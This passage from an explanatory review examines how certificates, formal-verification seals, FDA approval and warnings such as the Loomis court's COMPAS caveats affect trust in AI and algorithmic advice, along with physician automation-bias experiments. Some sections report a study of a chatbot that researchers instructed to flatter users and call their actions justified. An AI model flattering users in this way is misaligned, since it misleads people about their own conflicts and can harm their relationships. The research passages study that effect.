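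This problem affects much of the research. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, reviewed 28 discrete choice experiments from several countries, including Zhu's. Features related to performance mattered most in 18 of the 30 settings they covered. But in one experiment, diagnostic accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, while diagnosis time was 0, 15 or 30 minutes. Zhang and colleagues warn that the narrower range of times may have made time look less important than it is.

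The review gives only limited support to the idea that performance always comes first. In four of the seven decision-support settings, features such as interaction with the tool and its presentation came first. The review also contains little evidence about approval. Only three of the 27 studies varied anything that Zhang and colleagues classified as governance, and governance came first only in Zhu's.

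Zhang and colleagues also support the method by citing research in which choice experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of real choices. But a model can predict final choices well without correctly measuring how much each feature matters, especially if one or two large considerations decide most cases. The surveys are better evidence that patients care about approval than of how much approval would change what they do.

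### A robo-advisor with a mathematical proof

Experiments that show each person one tool, with or without a certificate, avoid the problem of side-by-side lists. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment with 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined they had inherited €100,000 and were considering letting an adviser at an online bank invest some of it. The rest would go into an account and lose value to inflation.

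The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had an AI adviser called FinBot, and the fourth had a certified human adviser. The first FinBot group read nothing about checks on FinBot's quality. The second read that TÜV, a German inspection company best known for checking cars, had certified that FinBot met standards and followed appropriate processes. The third read that FinBot had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property.

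Unlike testing, formal verification covers every possible input. A tester might try FinBot on 10,000 invented customers and find that all the risk-averse ones received low-risk investments, but the next risk-averse customer could still receive a risky one. To verify the program, engineers write the rule as a logical formula stating that FinBot recommends a low-risk portfolio to every possible risk-averse customer. A specialised program then either proves the formula or finds a customer for whom it fails. Tausch and colleagues therefore expected the proof to raise trust more than the certificate, and the certificate more than no information.

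| Adviser | Trust before results, from 1 to 5 | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no quality information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three FinBot groups. Trust was, if anything, slightly lower with a certificate or proof. The median investment was €15,000 higher for the verified FinBot than for the other two, and Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals may influence behaviour without people realising it. The evidence for this is weak, because many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so the median can change a lot if a few people choose differently. The verified group also had the largest share of people who invested nothing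 with FinBot, at 7.5%.

On average, people invested €4,347 more with the verified FinBot than with the one without quality information. Individual investments varied widely (standard deviation about €31,000), so the 95% interval for this difference runs from roughly −€3,000 to €12,000. The experiment therefore does not show that verification increased investment, but it does not rule out a substantial increase either.

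Participants had some good reasons to ignore the proof, which guaranteed that FinBot would respect their preferences but not that its investments would make money. People in the certified group also read that certification did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly, and people in the verified group read that verification did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. As with the cancer calculator, these caveats may have cancelled some of the descriptions' benefit. The money was also imaginary, so participants lost nothing by ignoring the information.

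The one clear effect of the quality information was that people who read about the proof were more confident that they understood how FinBot worked and what it could do. Their average rating was 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for those who read no such information. The study did not test whether they actually understood it better.

Results influenced participants much more than credentials did. At the end, participants read that after five years the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. Those who read about a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, and those who read about a loss rated it at 3.42. Participants also read that market conditions were one of the causes, and a single five-year result is weak evidence of an adviser's skill. The speed-dating experiments showed the same pattern, with a score from 20 dates outweighing the stated accuracy.

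### When a seal changes trust

An earlier experiment, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals on AI systems generally did not change people's trust, but did increase it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants understood seals for formal verification least, although verification was what they most wanted from a seal. Such seals may therefore need a plain explanation to reassure people.

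Other researchers have found that certification labels do raise trust in AI. The results may be mixed because seals help only when trust is low to begin with. Tausch and colleagues cite research on website seals by Martin Adam and others, who found that a seal could raise trust in a site that seemed somewhat untrustworthy, but added nothing once the site seemed trustworthy enough. FinBot may have seemed trustworthy enough before participants reached the certificate, because it was presented on a well-designed page from a bank. The experiment could not test this explanation because it did not vary how trustworthy the bank appeared.

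A seal's effect may also wear off with use. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a company's summary of an experiment, reports that 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Before they used it, their average trust rating was 3.53 if the system was certified and 3.19 if it was not. Afterwards, certification no longer directly affected trust, and the system's reliability had the strongest influence. People whose certified system performed badly felt more let down, which reduced their trust. But certification also led users of the unreliable system to accept its correct advice more often, so it may have had some benefit for reliance, though the summary lacks the detail needed to judge how much.

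Labels can also change trust with little effect on reliance. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on AI systems that tend to flatter users or agree with them. Labels that disclosed this tendency slightly lowered people's trust in the system and their view of its objectivity, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. A label that disclosed only that the system was AI made no difference compared with no label. If certificates work similarly, higher trust ratings after a seal is added would be poor evidence that people follow the tool's advice more.

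### Who should certify

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, asked 16 people, most of whom used or developed AI at work, who should issue a seal for AI. The interviewees looked at prototype labels that graded AI models on qualities such as accuracy and energy use, in the style of the European Union's energy labels for household appliances. One compared the experience to looking for a washing machine in a shop.

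Many interviewees wanted a central, official and independent authority to issue the labels but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried about bias. One thought an authority could be bribed, and another feared companies would trick the system, as they had with labels for organic food. One participant would have been reassured by a university's stamp.

Interviewees disagreed about self-certification. Some wanted central control so that companies could not invent their own labels. Others liked open access to the certification software because they could run it themselves and check the result. One suggested that users should do the certifying, and another would rather test the models than rely on a label. An open method could replace trust in an institution for people with the skill to run such a test, but most patients and savers could not use it.

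The interviewees also misread some of the labels, although most had experience of building AI systems. One took "robustness" as a sign that a model seldom made things up, but the label referred to resistance to small, deliberate changes in the input. An honest certifier would not have prevented that mistake. The sample was small, the researchers recruited partly through their own networks, and five participants had worked with at least one of the researchers. The interviews are therefore more useful for identifying concerns than for estimating how common they are.

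### What approval proves

By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Bracic and colleagues say its approval ensures "a baseline level of functioning". They add that a national body, such as a testing laboratory, can help establish that a tool is useful in clinical practice, and that a local review can show that it works in a particular hospital. Many medical AI systems fall outside the FDA's authority, so a tool without approval has not necessarily failed a test.

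Manufacturers brought most of the authorised devices to market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to devices already on sale, which does not always require a new clinical study. In 2024 Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that 226 of 521 authorised AI devices, or about 43%, had no published clinical validation. Some manufacturers may have had unpublished evidence, and a device without published validation may still work well, but doctors and patients could not check. The FDA has authorised many more devices since, so the share may have changed.

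It is unclear how much of this patients know. Neither Zhu nor Bracic and colleagues asked participants what they thought approval involved. Patients could take FDA approval to mean that a tool has been shown to work on people like them. Shoppers made a similar assumption about WebTrust, a seal that accountants gave to online shops with sound business and security practices. In a 1999 study by Richard Houston and Gary Taylor, cited by Tausch and colleagues, shoppers who saw the seal also expected better products, which the accountants had not examined. Rules that require developers to disclose their validation would help only if patients or their doctors read the results.

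Such a misunderstanding could affect what patients do next. When Zhu's participants saw a single label that mentioned approval, their odds of feeling they had all the information they needed were about twice as high, and their odds of wanting a second opinion were 37% lower. Skipping a second opinion could spare patients an unnecessary appointment if the device has strong clinical evidence behind it, but they may miss the only independent check available to them if nobody has published a clinical test of the device.

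## Warnings about a tool's limits: risk scores in court

A warning is a credibility cue that describes a tool's weaknesses so that people will rely on the tool less, or more carefully, whereas developers use certificates and approvals to raise trust. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court in the US required warnings with a risk score that judges see at sentencing. The court expected the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give the score. Researchers have since tested similar warnings on laypeople.

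### The Loomis case

The ruling was the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The scores, shown as bars on a scale from one to ten, indicated a high risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending and of violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. His sentences on the two charges totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

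Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. One reason was that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treats its method as a trade secret, so he could not check whether his scores were accurate. His expert witness testified that a court does not know whether COMPAS compares a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

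The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Any background report with a COMPAS assessment must state these limits and also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs its factors and calculates its scores.
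- The scores come from data about groups, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools also need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
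- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court offered no evidence that such warnings work, and the case itself gives some reason for doubt. The report on Loomis already included a caveat that risk scores were not intended to determine whether an offender is incarcerated. The prosecutor still presented the scores as a factor in choosing the sentence, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. The judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded the scores had carried little or no weight. That may be true, but people cannot easily tell how much a number they have seen has influenced them.

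### The missing validation study

The fourth warning to judges is that COMPAS has not been externally validated in their state. The warning omits the results of tests elsewhere, although the Wisconsin Supreme Court discussed several in its opinion. A New York study found that the tool's reoffending scale had satisfactory accuracy. In California, a 2007 report found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 report found that the general reoffending scale met the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not.

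More results are now available. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, cites AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools that courts use, including COMPAS. A judge in a state without its own study could therefore reasonably expect COMPAS to rank defendants better than chance but far from perfectly.

The level of risk behind a score is harder to carry over from one state to another. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain score reoffend in the national sample. In Wisconsin the figure might be 45% or 70%, because the state's offenders, policing or supervision differ. The warning does not indicate which is more likely, so a judge who takes it seriously can become less certain of the estimate but has no reason to raise or lower it.

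A local study might not settle the question either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies check whether the predicted risks are calibrated. Researchers also cannot observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. If judges tend to jail people who are dangerous in ways the records do not show, data from released defendants will understate the risk at any given score.

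### Testing the warnings on people with jury experience

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience but no legal training. The participants judged defendants from fifty past cases in which the researchers knew who had reoffended within two years. In most versions of the experiment, they made their own decision before seeing the machine's prediction.

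The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Similarly, the family doctors with the cancer calculator often adjusted how inclined they were to refer a patient but seldom reversed their decision.

The results were essentially the same when Engel and Grgić-Hlača rewrote the court's legal language in plain terms, in case participants had not understood it, and when they added the machine's low accuracy, in case participants needed to know how often it was wrong. The results also stayed the same when the researchers included more defendants who had committed violent crimes.

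Another possible explanation is that the machine had too little influence for a warning to reduce. People who have already committed to an answer may stick to it whatever the machine predicts. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked laypeople to predict reoffending in fifty cases from Broward County, Florida, before and after they saw a computer's prediction. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the participants changed their answers in only 7% of cases. With so few changes, even a perfect warning could prevent only the mistakes among them. Paying participants for correct predictions did not make them more responsive to the advice, though paying them to follow it did.

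Engel and Grgić-Hlača checked this by showing some participants the machine's prediction before they had made any decision, so that it could shape their first impression of the defendant. The court's warnings still had no effect on whether these participants granted bail.

Only a much stronger treatment made a clear difference. When participants learned the outcomes of their cases and earned money for being right, the effect was small and of borderline significance. When the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, participants became significantly less likely to follow the machine's advice. However, they followed it less when it was closer to the truth, so the treatment led them to reject the more accurate advice.

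Relying less on all risk scores alike does harm if the tool is right in most of the cases where its score and the person's judgment differ. A warning that applies equally to every defendant improves decisions only if the person can tell which scores to doubt, or if the tool is less accurate than the person.

### Whether people can tell good scores from bad

An experiment published in 2019 tested the court's warning about minority offenders on its own. The 225 participants, recruited from Mechanical Turk, predicted whether 40 real defendants from Broward County would reoffend within two years. One group saw only a short profile of each defendant, another also saw the COMPAS score, and a third saw the score with the warning below it. Participants earned $1, plus a $2 bonus if more than 65% of their predictions were right.

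| Information shown | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and COMPAS score | 51.0% |
| Profile, score and warning | 53.5% |

COMPAS itself was right 65% of the time. The differences between the three groups could easily be due to chance, so neither the score nor the warning detectably changed accuracy. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the warning. But overall accuracy can miss the effects of a warning about race. Participants could have become more lenient towards black defendants and been right in some cases and wrong in others, which would leave the average unchanged.

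The scores influenced people's estimates without making them more accurate. In a follow-up experiment without warnings, one group saw the real scores lowered by three points and another saw them raised by three, within the limits of the ten-point scale. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, and the second rated the same defendants at 5.96. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people start from a number they have seen and adjust too little. A false score would presumably pull a judge's estimate in the same way, unless the judge could tell it was false.

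Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found little sign that people could recognise poor predictions. They built one model to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or be rearrested before it, with an AUC of 0.66, and another to predict whether borrowers would default on loans, with an AUC of 0.71. 1,156 people judged defendants and 732 judged borrowers, each judging 40 cases. Some saw no prediction. The others saw the model's prediction in one of five ways, such as with an explanation or only after making their own estimate.

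Each participant received a different random selection of cases, so the model was more accurate for some than for others. At the end, participants rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Those whose cases it had predicted more accurately did not rate it higher in any of the ten combinations of task and presentation, and they rated it lower in three. In their individual estimates, people relied more on the model's better predictions in only one combination, when they judged loans and were given explanations, and relied more on its worse predictions in three.

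Green and Chen apply these findings to Loomis. The court expected judges to use their discretion with each score, which requires them to recognise when a score is poor. But the task in the experiment was very hard, because most participants never learned the outcomes for the defendants or borrowers and so had almost no evidence of how well the model was doing. The measure of reliance was also harsh, because it counted a sensible risk estimate of 20% as a bad prediction whenever the predicted event happened. Judges face much the same difficulty, since they seldom learn the outcome, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether a risk estimate was right.

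Participants who learned the outcome after each case relied on the model no more wisely and made less accurate predictions than those who saw only its predictions. In the pretrial task, they matched the model's estimate in 43% of first cases but only 26% of later ones. Many moved to estimates of 0% or 100%, apparently because each outcome was either yes or no. Something similar may explain why feedback and graphical warnings backfired in the jury experiment. People who see a few low-risk defendants reoffend may conclude that the tool is useless, even if its estimates were reasonable.

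Green and Chen also found a racial bias that no warning about the score itself would address. When the model's estimate was higher than the one people usually made without it, its average influence on predictions, measured on the same scale as the weight of advice, was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. The model did not use race as an input, but participants could see each defendant's race. The gap between black and white defendants was only 0.07 among people who made their own estimate first, although Green and Chen calculated influence slightly differently for that group. This group also made the most accurate predictions in both tasks, so asking judges to write down an estimate before they open the score might do more good than a warning.

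### How judges respond to risk scores

All these participants were laypeople with only a small payment at stake. Judges have training and experience, and must give reasons for their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and they find no evidence that judges rely on the scores too much.

Their best evidence comes from the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, another American risk tool, in some cases but not in others. They followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but receiving them did not significantly change how often judges wrongly released or wrongly restricted defendants. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies did find small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted such tools, but more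 than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, a risk score's influence on sentencing shrank over time, whereas it would have grown if judges were becoming dependent on the score.

These studies measured how judges respond to scores, not to warnings. But if judges already override scores freely, a warning against trusting scores too much addresses the wrong problem. The quality of the overrides matters more, and it varies from judge to judge. In a study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm would have. These judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating features. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. A general warning could encourage both groups to trust their own judgement.

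### Warnings that reduced errors

The most encouraging results come from a task where people could see for themselves that the AI was wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), of the University of Deusto in Spain, asked participants in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. The diagnosis depended on whether a sample had more dark or light cells, and participants first had to show in a practice round that they could make this diagnosis.

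Participants then classified 60 samples while the screen showed a recommendation from a supposed AI system. The AI was right about 50 samples and wrong about the other ten. Those ten all had the same proportions, with one colour making up 60% of the cells. The researchers then switched the AI off and had participants classify 25 more samples alone, to see whether they had learned its mistakes.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased.

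| Experiment and message | Errors on the misleading type of sample, AI on | Errors on the same type, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never saw AI advice | 4% | 6% |

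Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise the risk of error instead of the accuracy rate. The order of the three groups in the first experiment fits that advice, but the difference between the "wrong" and "correct" wordings was not statistically significant. The only significant pairwise difference was between students who read "20% wrong" and those who read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted phase. Earlier findings on wording are mixed. Vicente and Matute cite one study in which the wording affected how people used a diagnostic aid, and work by Kim and Song in which any performance figure, positive or negative, made people more cautious.

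The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment, but the same message barely reduced them in the third while the AI was giving advice. After the AI was turned off in the third experiment, people who had not read the warning made significantly more errors than people who had never seen AI advice, but people who had read it did not. This suggests the warning helped people avoid learning the AI's mistake, though the evidence is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

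In the first experiment, people who had read warnings about the AI's errors did about as well as the others on the samples where its advice was correct. They could classify those samples without help, so doubting the advice did not hurt their performance.

Knowing the error rate was not enough to keep people from following wrong advice. In the first experiment, students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed the most wrong advice. Yet when asked afterwards how many of its recommendations had been wrong, they estimated 22%, the closest of any group to the true 17%. A message at the start may have worked by prompting people to look carefully at each sample before they got into the habit of agreeing.

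### A warning label on a flattering chatbot

In the court experiments, warnings changed estimates and confidence but not decisions. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, the study from the previous section, reports a similar result. Its participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Throughout the conversation, a banner above it displayed a warning. One version said that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and another added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

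These warnings lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people less willing to use the chatbot again. The warnings did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Nor did they change how understood and cared for people felt. The researchers suggest that flattery may work through those feelings, which a factual warning does not address. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them.

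The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the title implies. The two warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the statistically significant 0.11 for objectivity. The 95% intervals for this belief reach 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect they cared about, so a useful effect remains possible. The result for making amends is firmer. With the stronger warning, the interval ends at 0.09, which rules out an improvement as large as 0.15. All the participants talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment could not measure how much influence a warning could have removed.

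### What a useful warning needs

The clearest difference between the Deusto task and the others is that participants could check the advice. People who worked without the AI misclassified only 4% of the samples on which it misled others, so participants who looked again because of the warning could usually find the right answer. People who predict reoffending are right only slightly more often than chance, and looking again at a defendant's age and record will not show them whether a score is wrong. Someone who discusses a quarrel with a chatbot also has little to check its advice against, having heard only one side. No experiment has yet varied the ease of checking while keeping the task and warning the same, so this explanation for the different results is still a hypothesis. People may also fail to check advice when they can. Even physicians can keep following a wrong classifier, as the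 next section describes.

A warning's effect may also depend on whether it concerns one case or all of them. Fact-checkers' labels on false content have reduced how much people believe and share it. Each label identifies a specific false claim, while the Loomis warnings are the same for every defendant, so the judge must work out which scores are affected.

Warnings about COMPAS could be more specific. In its opinion, the Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted guidance from the state's corrections department about the violence score. An offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score even without any violent offence. A judge can compare that description with the defendant's file in a minute. According to the guidance, staff are also likely to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases because of circumstances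 it does not take into account. The court included neither point in its compulsory warnings.

The warning about missing validation could become more useful too. The court said that if researchers complete a Wisconsin study, courts should be able to remove that warning or explain the results instead. Suppose the study found that 45% of local defendants with a certain score reoffended, compared with 60% in the national sample. A judge who read both figures would know to lower the estimate, and roughly by how much.

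## Wrong advice from a trusted source: experiments with physicians and civil servants

People who predict reoffending can seldom tell when a risk score is wrong, but a radiologist has the X-ray and the training to check a tool's advice, so she might catch its mistakes without any warning. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it, or to stop looking for such evidence once the system has given an answer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, trace the idea to research on aviation and health care, where psychologists offered two explanations: people assume that machines are superior, and checking takes effort.

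### Planting wrong advice

To detect automation bias, researchers plant wrong advice among correct advice and compare people's accuracy with and without it. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of patients correctly on their own, 85% when a tool gives them correct advice and 50% when it gives them wrong advice. Correct advice then gains them 15 points and wrong advice costs them 20. If all mistakes are equally serious, the tool helps on average only if it is right more often than a break-even rate:

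break-even accuracy = loss from wrong advice / (gain from correct advice + loss from wrong advice)

Here the rate is 20 / (15 + 20), or 57%. A tool that is right 80% of the time would therefore help these doctors, although they follow many of its mistakes.

When every doctor in an experiment receives advice, the experiment can measure the 35-point gap in performance between correct and wrong advice, but not how much of that gap comes from correct advice helping and how much from wrong advice hurting. Separating the two requires knowing how the doctors would have done without advice.

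Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also require researchers who want to blame automation to compare an algorithm's advice with the same advice from a person, because people defer to human experts too. By this stricter test, people who follow a great deal of wrong advice from an algorithm don't show automation bias if they would have followed a human adviser just as much.

### Chest X-rays with two labels

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) made that comparison with 265 physicians in the United States and Canada. Of these, 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

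Each physician read eight cases. Each case included an X-ray, a short patient history, and advice with findings and a diagnosis. The advice was accurate in six cases and wrong in two, which the researchers chose at random for each physician. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told half the physicians that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI and the other half that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions included the same credential, a performance record "on par with experts in the field".

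The physicians rated the advice on seven-point scales for agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the source again. They then accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a small change, or rejected it and gave their own.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in rated quality when advice was wrong | about 1.0 point | about 0.4 points |
| Rise in rated quality when the label named a human | about 0.5 points | No significant change |
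| Gap in diagnostic accuracy between accurate and wrong advice | about 40 points | about 38 points |
| Effect of the label on diagnostic accuracy | Not significant | Not significant |
| Followed the wrong advice in both cases | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected the wrong advice in both cases | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Radiologists rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than from Dr. Johnson, but they followed it about as often, and the label had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect the radiologists' real attitudes. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of the label.

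The advice itself mattered far more. Based on the shares in the table, radiologists followed about half of the wrong recommendations and the other physicians about 62%. These figures may overstate how well the physicians did, because the researchers counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the physician proposed instead.

Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who followed both wrong recommendations "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify a type of doctor. If every radiologist had an independent 50% chance of following each wrong recommendation, 25% would have followed both and 25% neither, which is close to the actual result. For the other physicians, a 62% chance each time would mean 39% following both and 14% following neither. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, such as attitudes to AI, significantly predicted who was susceptible.

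The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many misdiagnoses the wrong advice caused. Physicians were much less accurate after wrong advice than after accurate advice on two cases designed around known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart, but those who missed the problem after reading wrong advice might also have missed it without any. Gaube and colleagues left out an unaided group because they consider checking a diagnosis a different task from making one.

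The experiment also cannot show how the performance record affected the physicians' responses, because every physician read it. To measure its effect, researchers would have to give some physicians the same advice with a worse record or none.

### Doubting advice and accepting it anyway

The physicians in the X-ray experiment were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, so some may have sensed a problem without acting on it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses found a similar mismatch in an October 2026 pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendations for 21 invented patients. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were wrong, and participants learned after each one whether it had been correct.

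Participants rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point trust scale but still accepted half of them. They also did not accept 16% of the correct ones. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that lower trust in bad advice does not mean people will reject it. A plausible recommendation may be hard to check, and accepting it saves effort.

Still, the participants did not defer blindly. They made the right choice about 66% of the time, whereas accepting every recommendation would have been right 48% of the time and rejecting every one 52%. The researchers compared averages, so it is unclear whether the people who accepted a wrong recommendation were the ones who doubted it.

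### An AI's labels against sixty patients' outcomes

The X-ray advice came one case at a time, with no feedback. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI was wrong when they could watch the results accumulate. The participants, 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second, all said they worked as doctors. They had an average of 13 and 11 years' experience, respectively.

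The doctors imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one by one. An AI had classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

The classification was worthless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups. In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. After the last patient, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

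| Experiment and AI label | Patients the doctors treated | Judged effectiveness | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1: low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2: high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2: low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The two groups responded identically, so only the label can explain why the doctors treated them differently. In the first experiment, the doctors withheld a useful drug from many patients labelled "low sensitivity". In the second, they gave a useless drug mostly to patients without that label.

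Doctors who followed the label also saw results that seemed to confirm it. An average doctor in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the other 30. With the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and only 14 in the second, because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the mistake, the doctor had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

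Even a doctor who did so had limited evidence. If 70% of treated patients recover in both groups, with 27 treated in one and 17 in the other, the 95% interval for the true difference is about 28 points either way. The doctors' ratings of the two groups differed by only 18.5 points on average. So someone with good reason to trust the classification could have kept some belief in it after seeing all 60 patients.

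The doctors' ratings in the second experiment are harder to justify. The average doctor treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. Equal recovery rates in groups of that size make an effect above roughly 23 points unlikely, yet the doctors rated the drug 47 and 68. The higher rating in each experiment is close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many doctors may therefore have judged the drug only by the patients they treated. Psychologists call the resulting belief in a useless treatment an illusion of causality.

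Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among anonymous internet users, so medical training did not remove it. They accept that some deference may have been reasonable, because doctors learn to work within established protocols and knew nothing about an invented disease. But they argue the recovery rates should at least have changed the doctors' judgement of the drug.

### What the doctors may have assumed about validation

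The instructions did not mention whether anyone had tested the classification system. Vinas and colleagues suspect that the doctors assumed it was already validated and free of errors, as they might with a new system in a real hospital. If so, a missing credibility cue had the same effect as a favourable one. The researchers also think the doctors would have taken the patients' outcomes more seriously if the instructions had described the system as experimental.

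The first experiment offers only indirect evidence, because nobody asked the doctors what they had assumed about testing before they began. Afterwards, they rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but these ratings did not predict how they had treated the patients.

A test would randomly assign doctors to read that outsiders had validated the system, that it was experimental and untested, or nothing about testing. If doctors assume a system has been validated unless told otherwise, those who read nothing about testing should behave like those who read that it was validated, and those who read that it was experimental should treat the two groups of patients more equally. The researchers should also ask some doctors in advance how likely they think it is that anyone has tested the system.

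The test would need a version in which the classification is correct. Otherwise, a doctor who ignores every experimental system would seem to have learned from the evidence.

A follow-up experiment should also separate how doctors interpret evidence from how they gather it. Doctors who trust the labels treat few "low sensitivity" patients, so they see little evidence that could change their minds. Some participants could instead see an identical set of treated and untreated past patients before they judge the drug. Based on the spread in the first experiment, about 75 doctors per description would give an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the 34-point treatment gap. Detecting a 10-point change would require about 210 doctors per description.

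### Explanations that persuade

Many AI systems now explain their answers in fluent prose. An explanation is about the case rather than the tool, so it is not a credibility cue in the usual sense, but readers may take good writing as a sign of good judgement. *Nature Medicine* published a test of this in August 2026, with nearly 800 participants. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint, gives the details.

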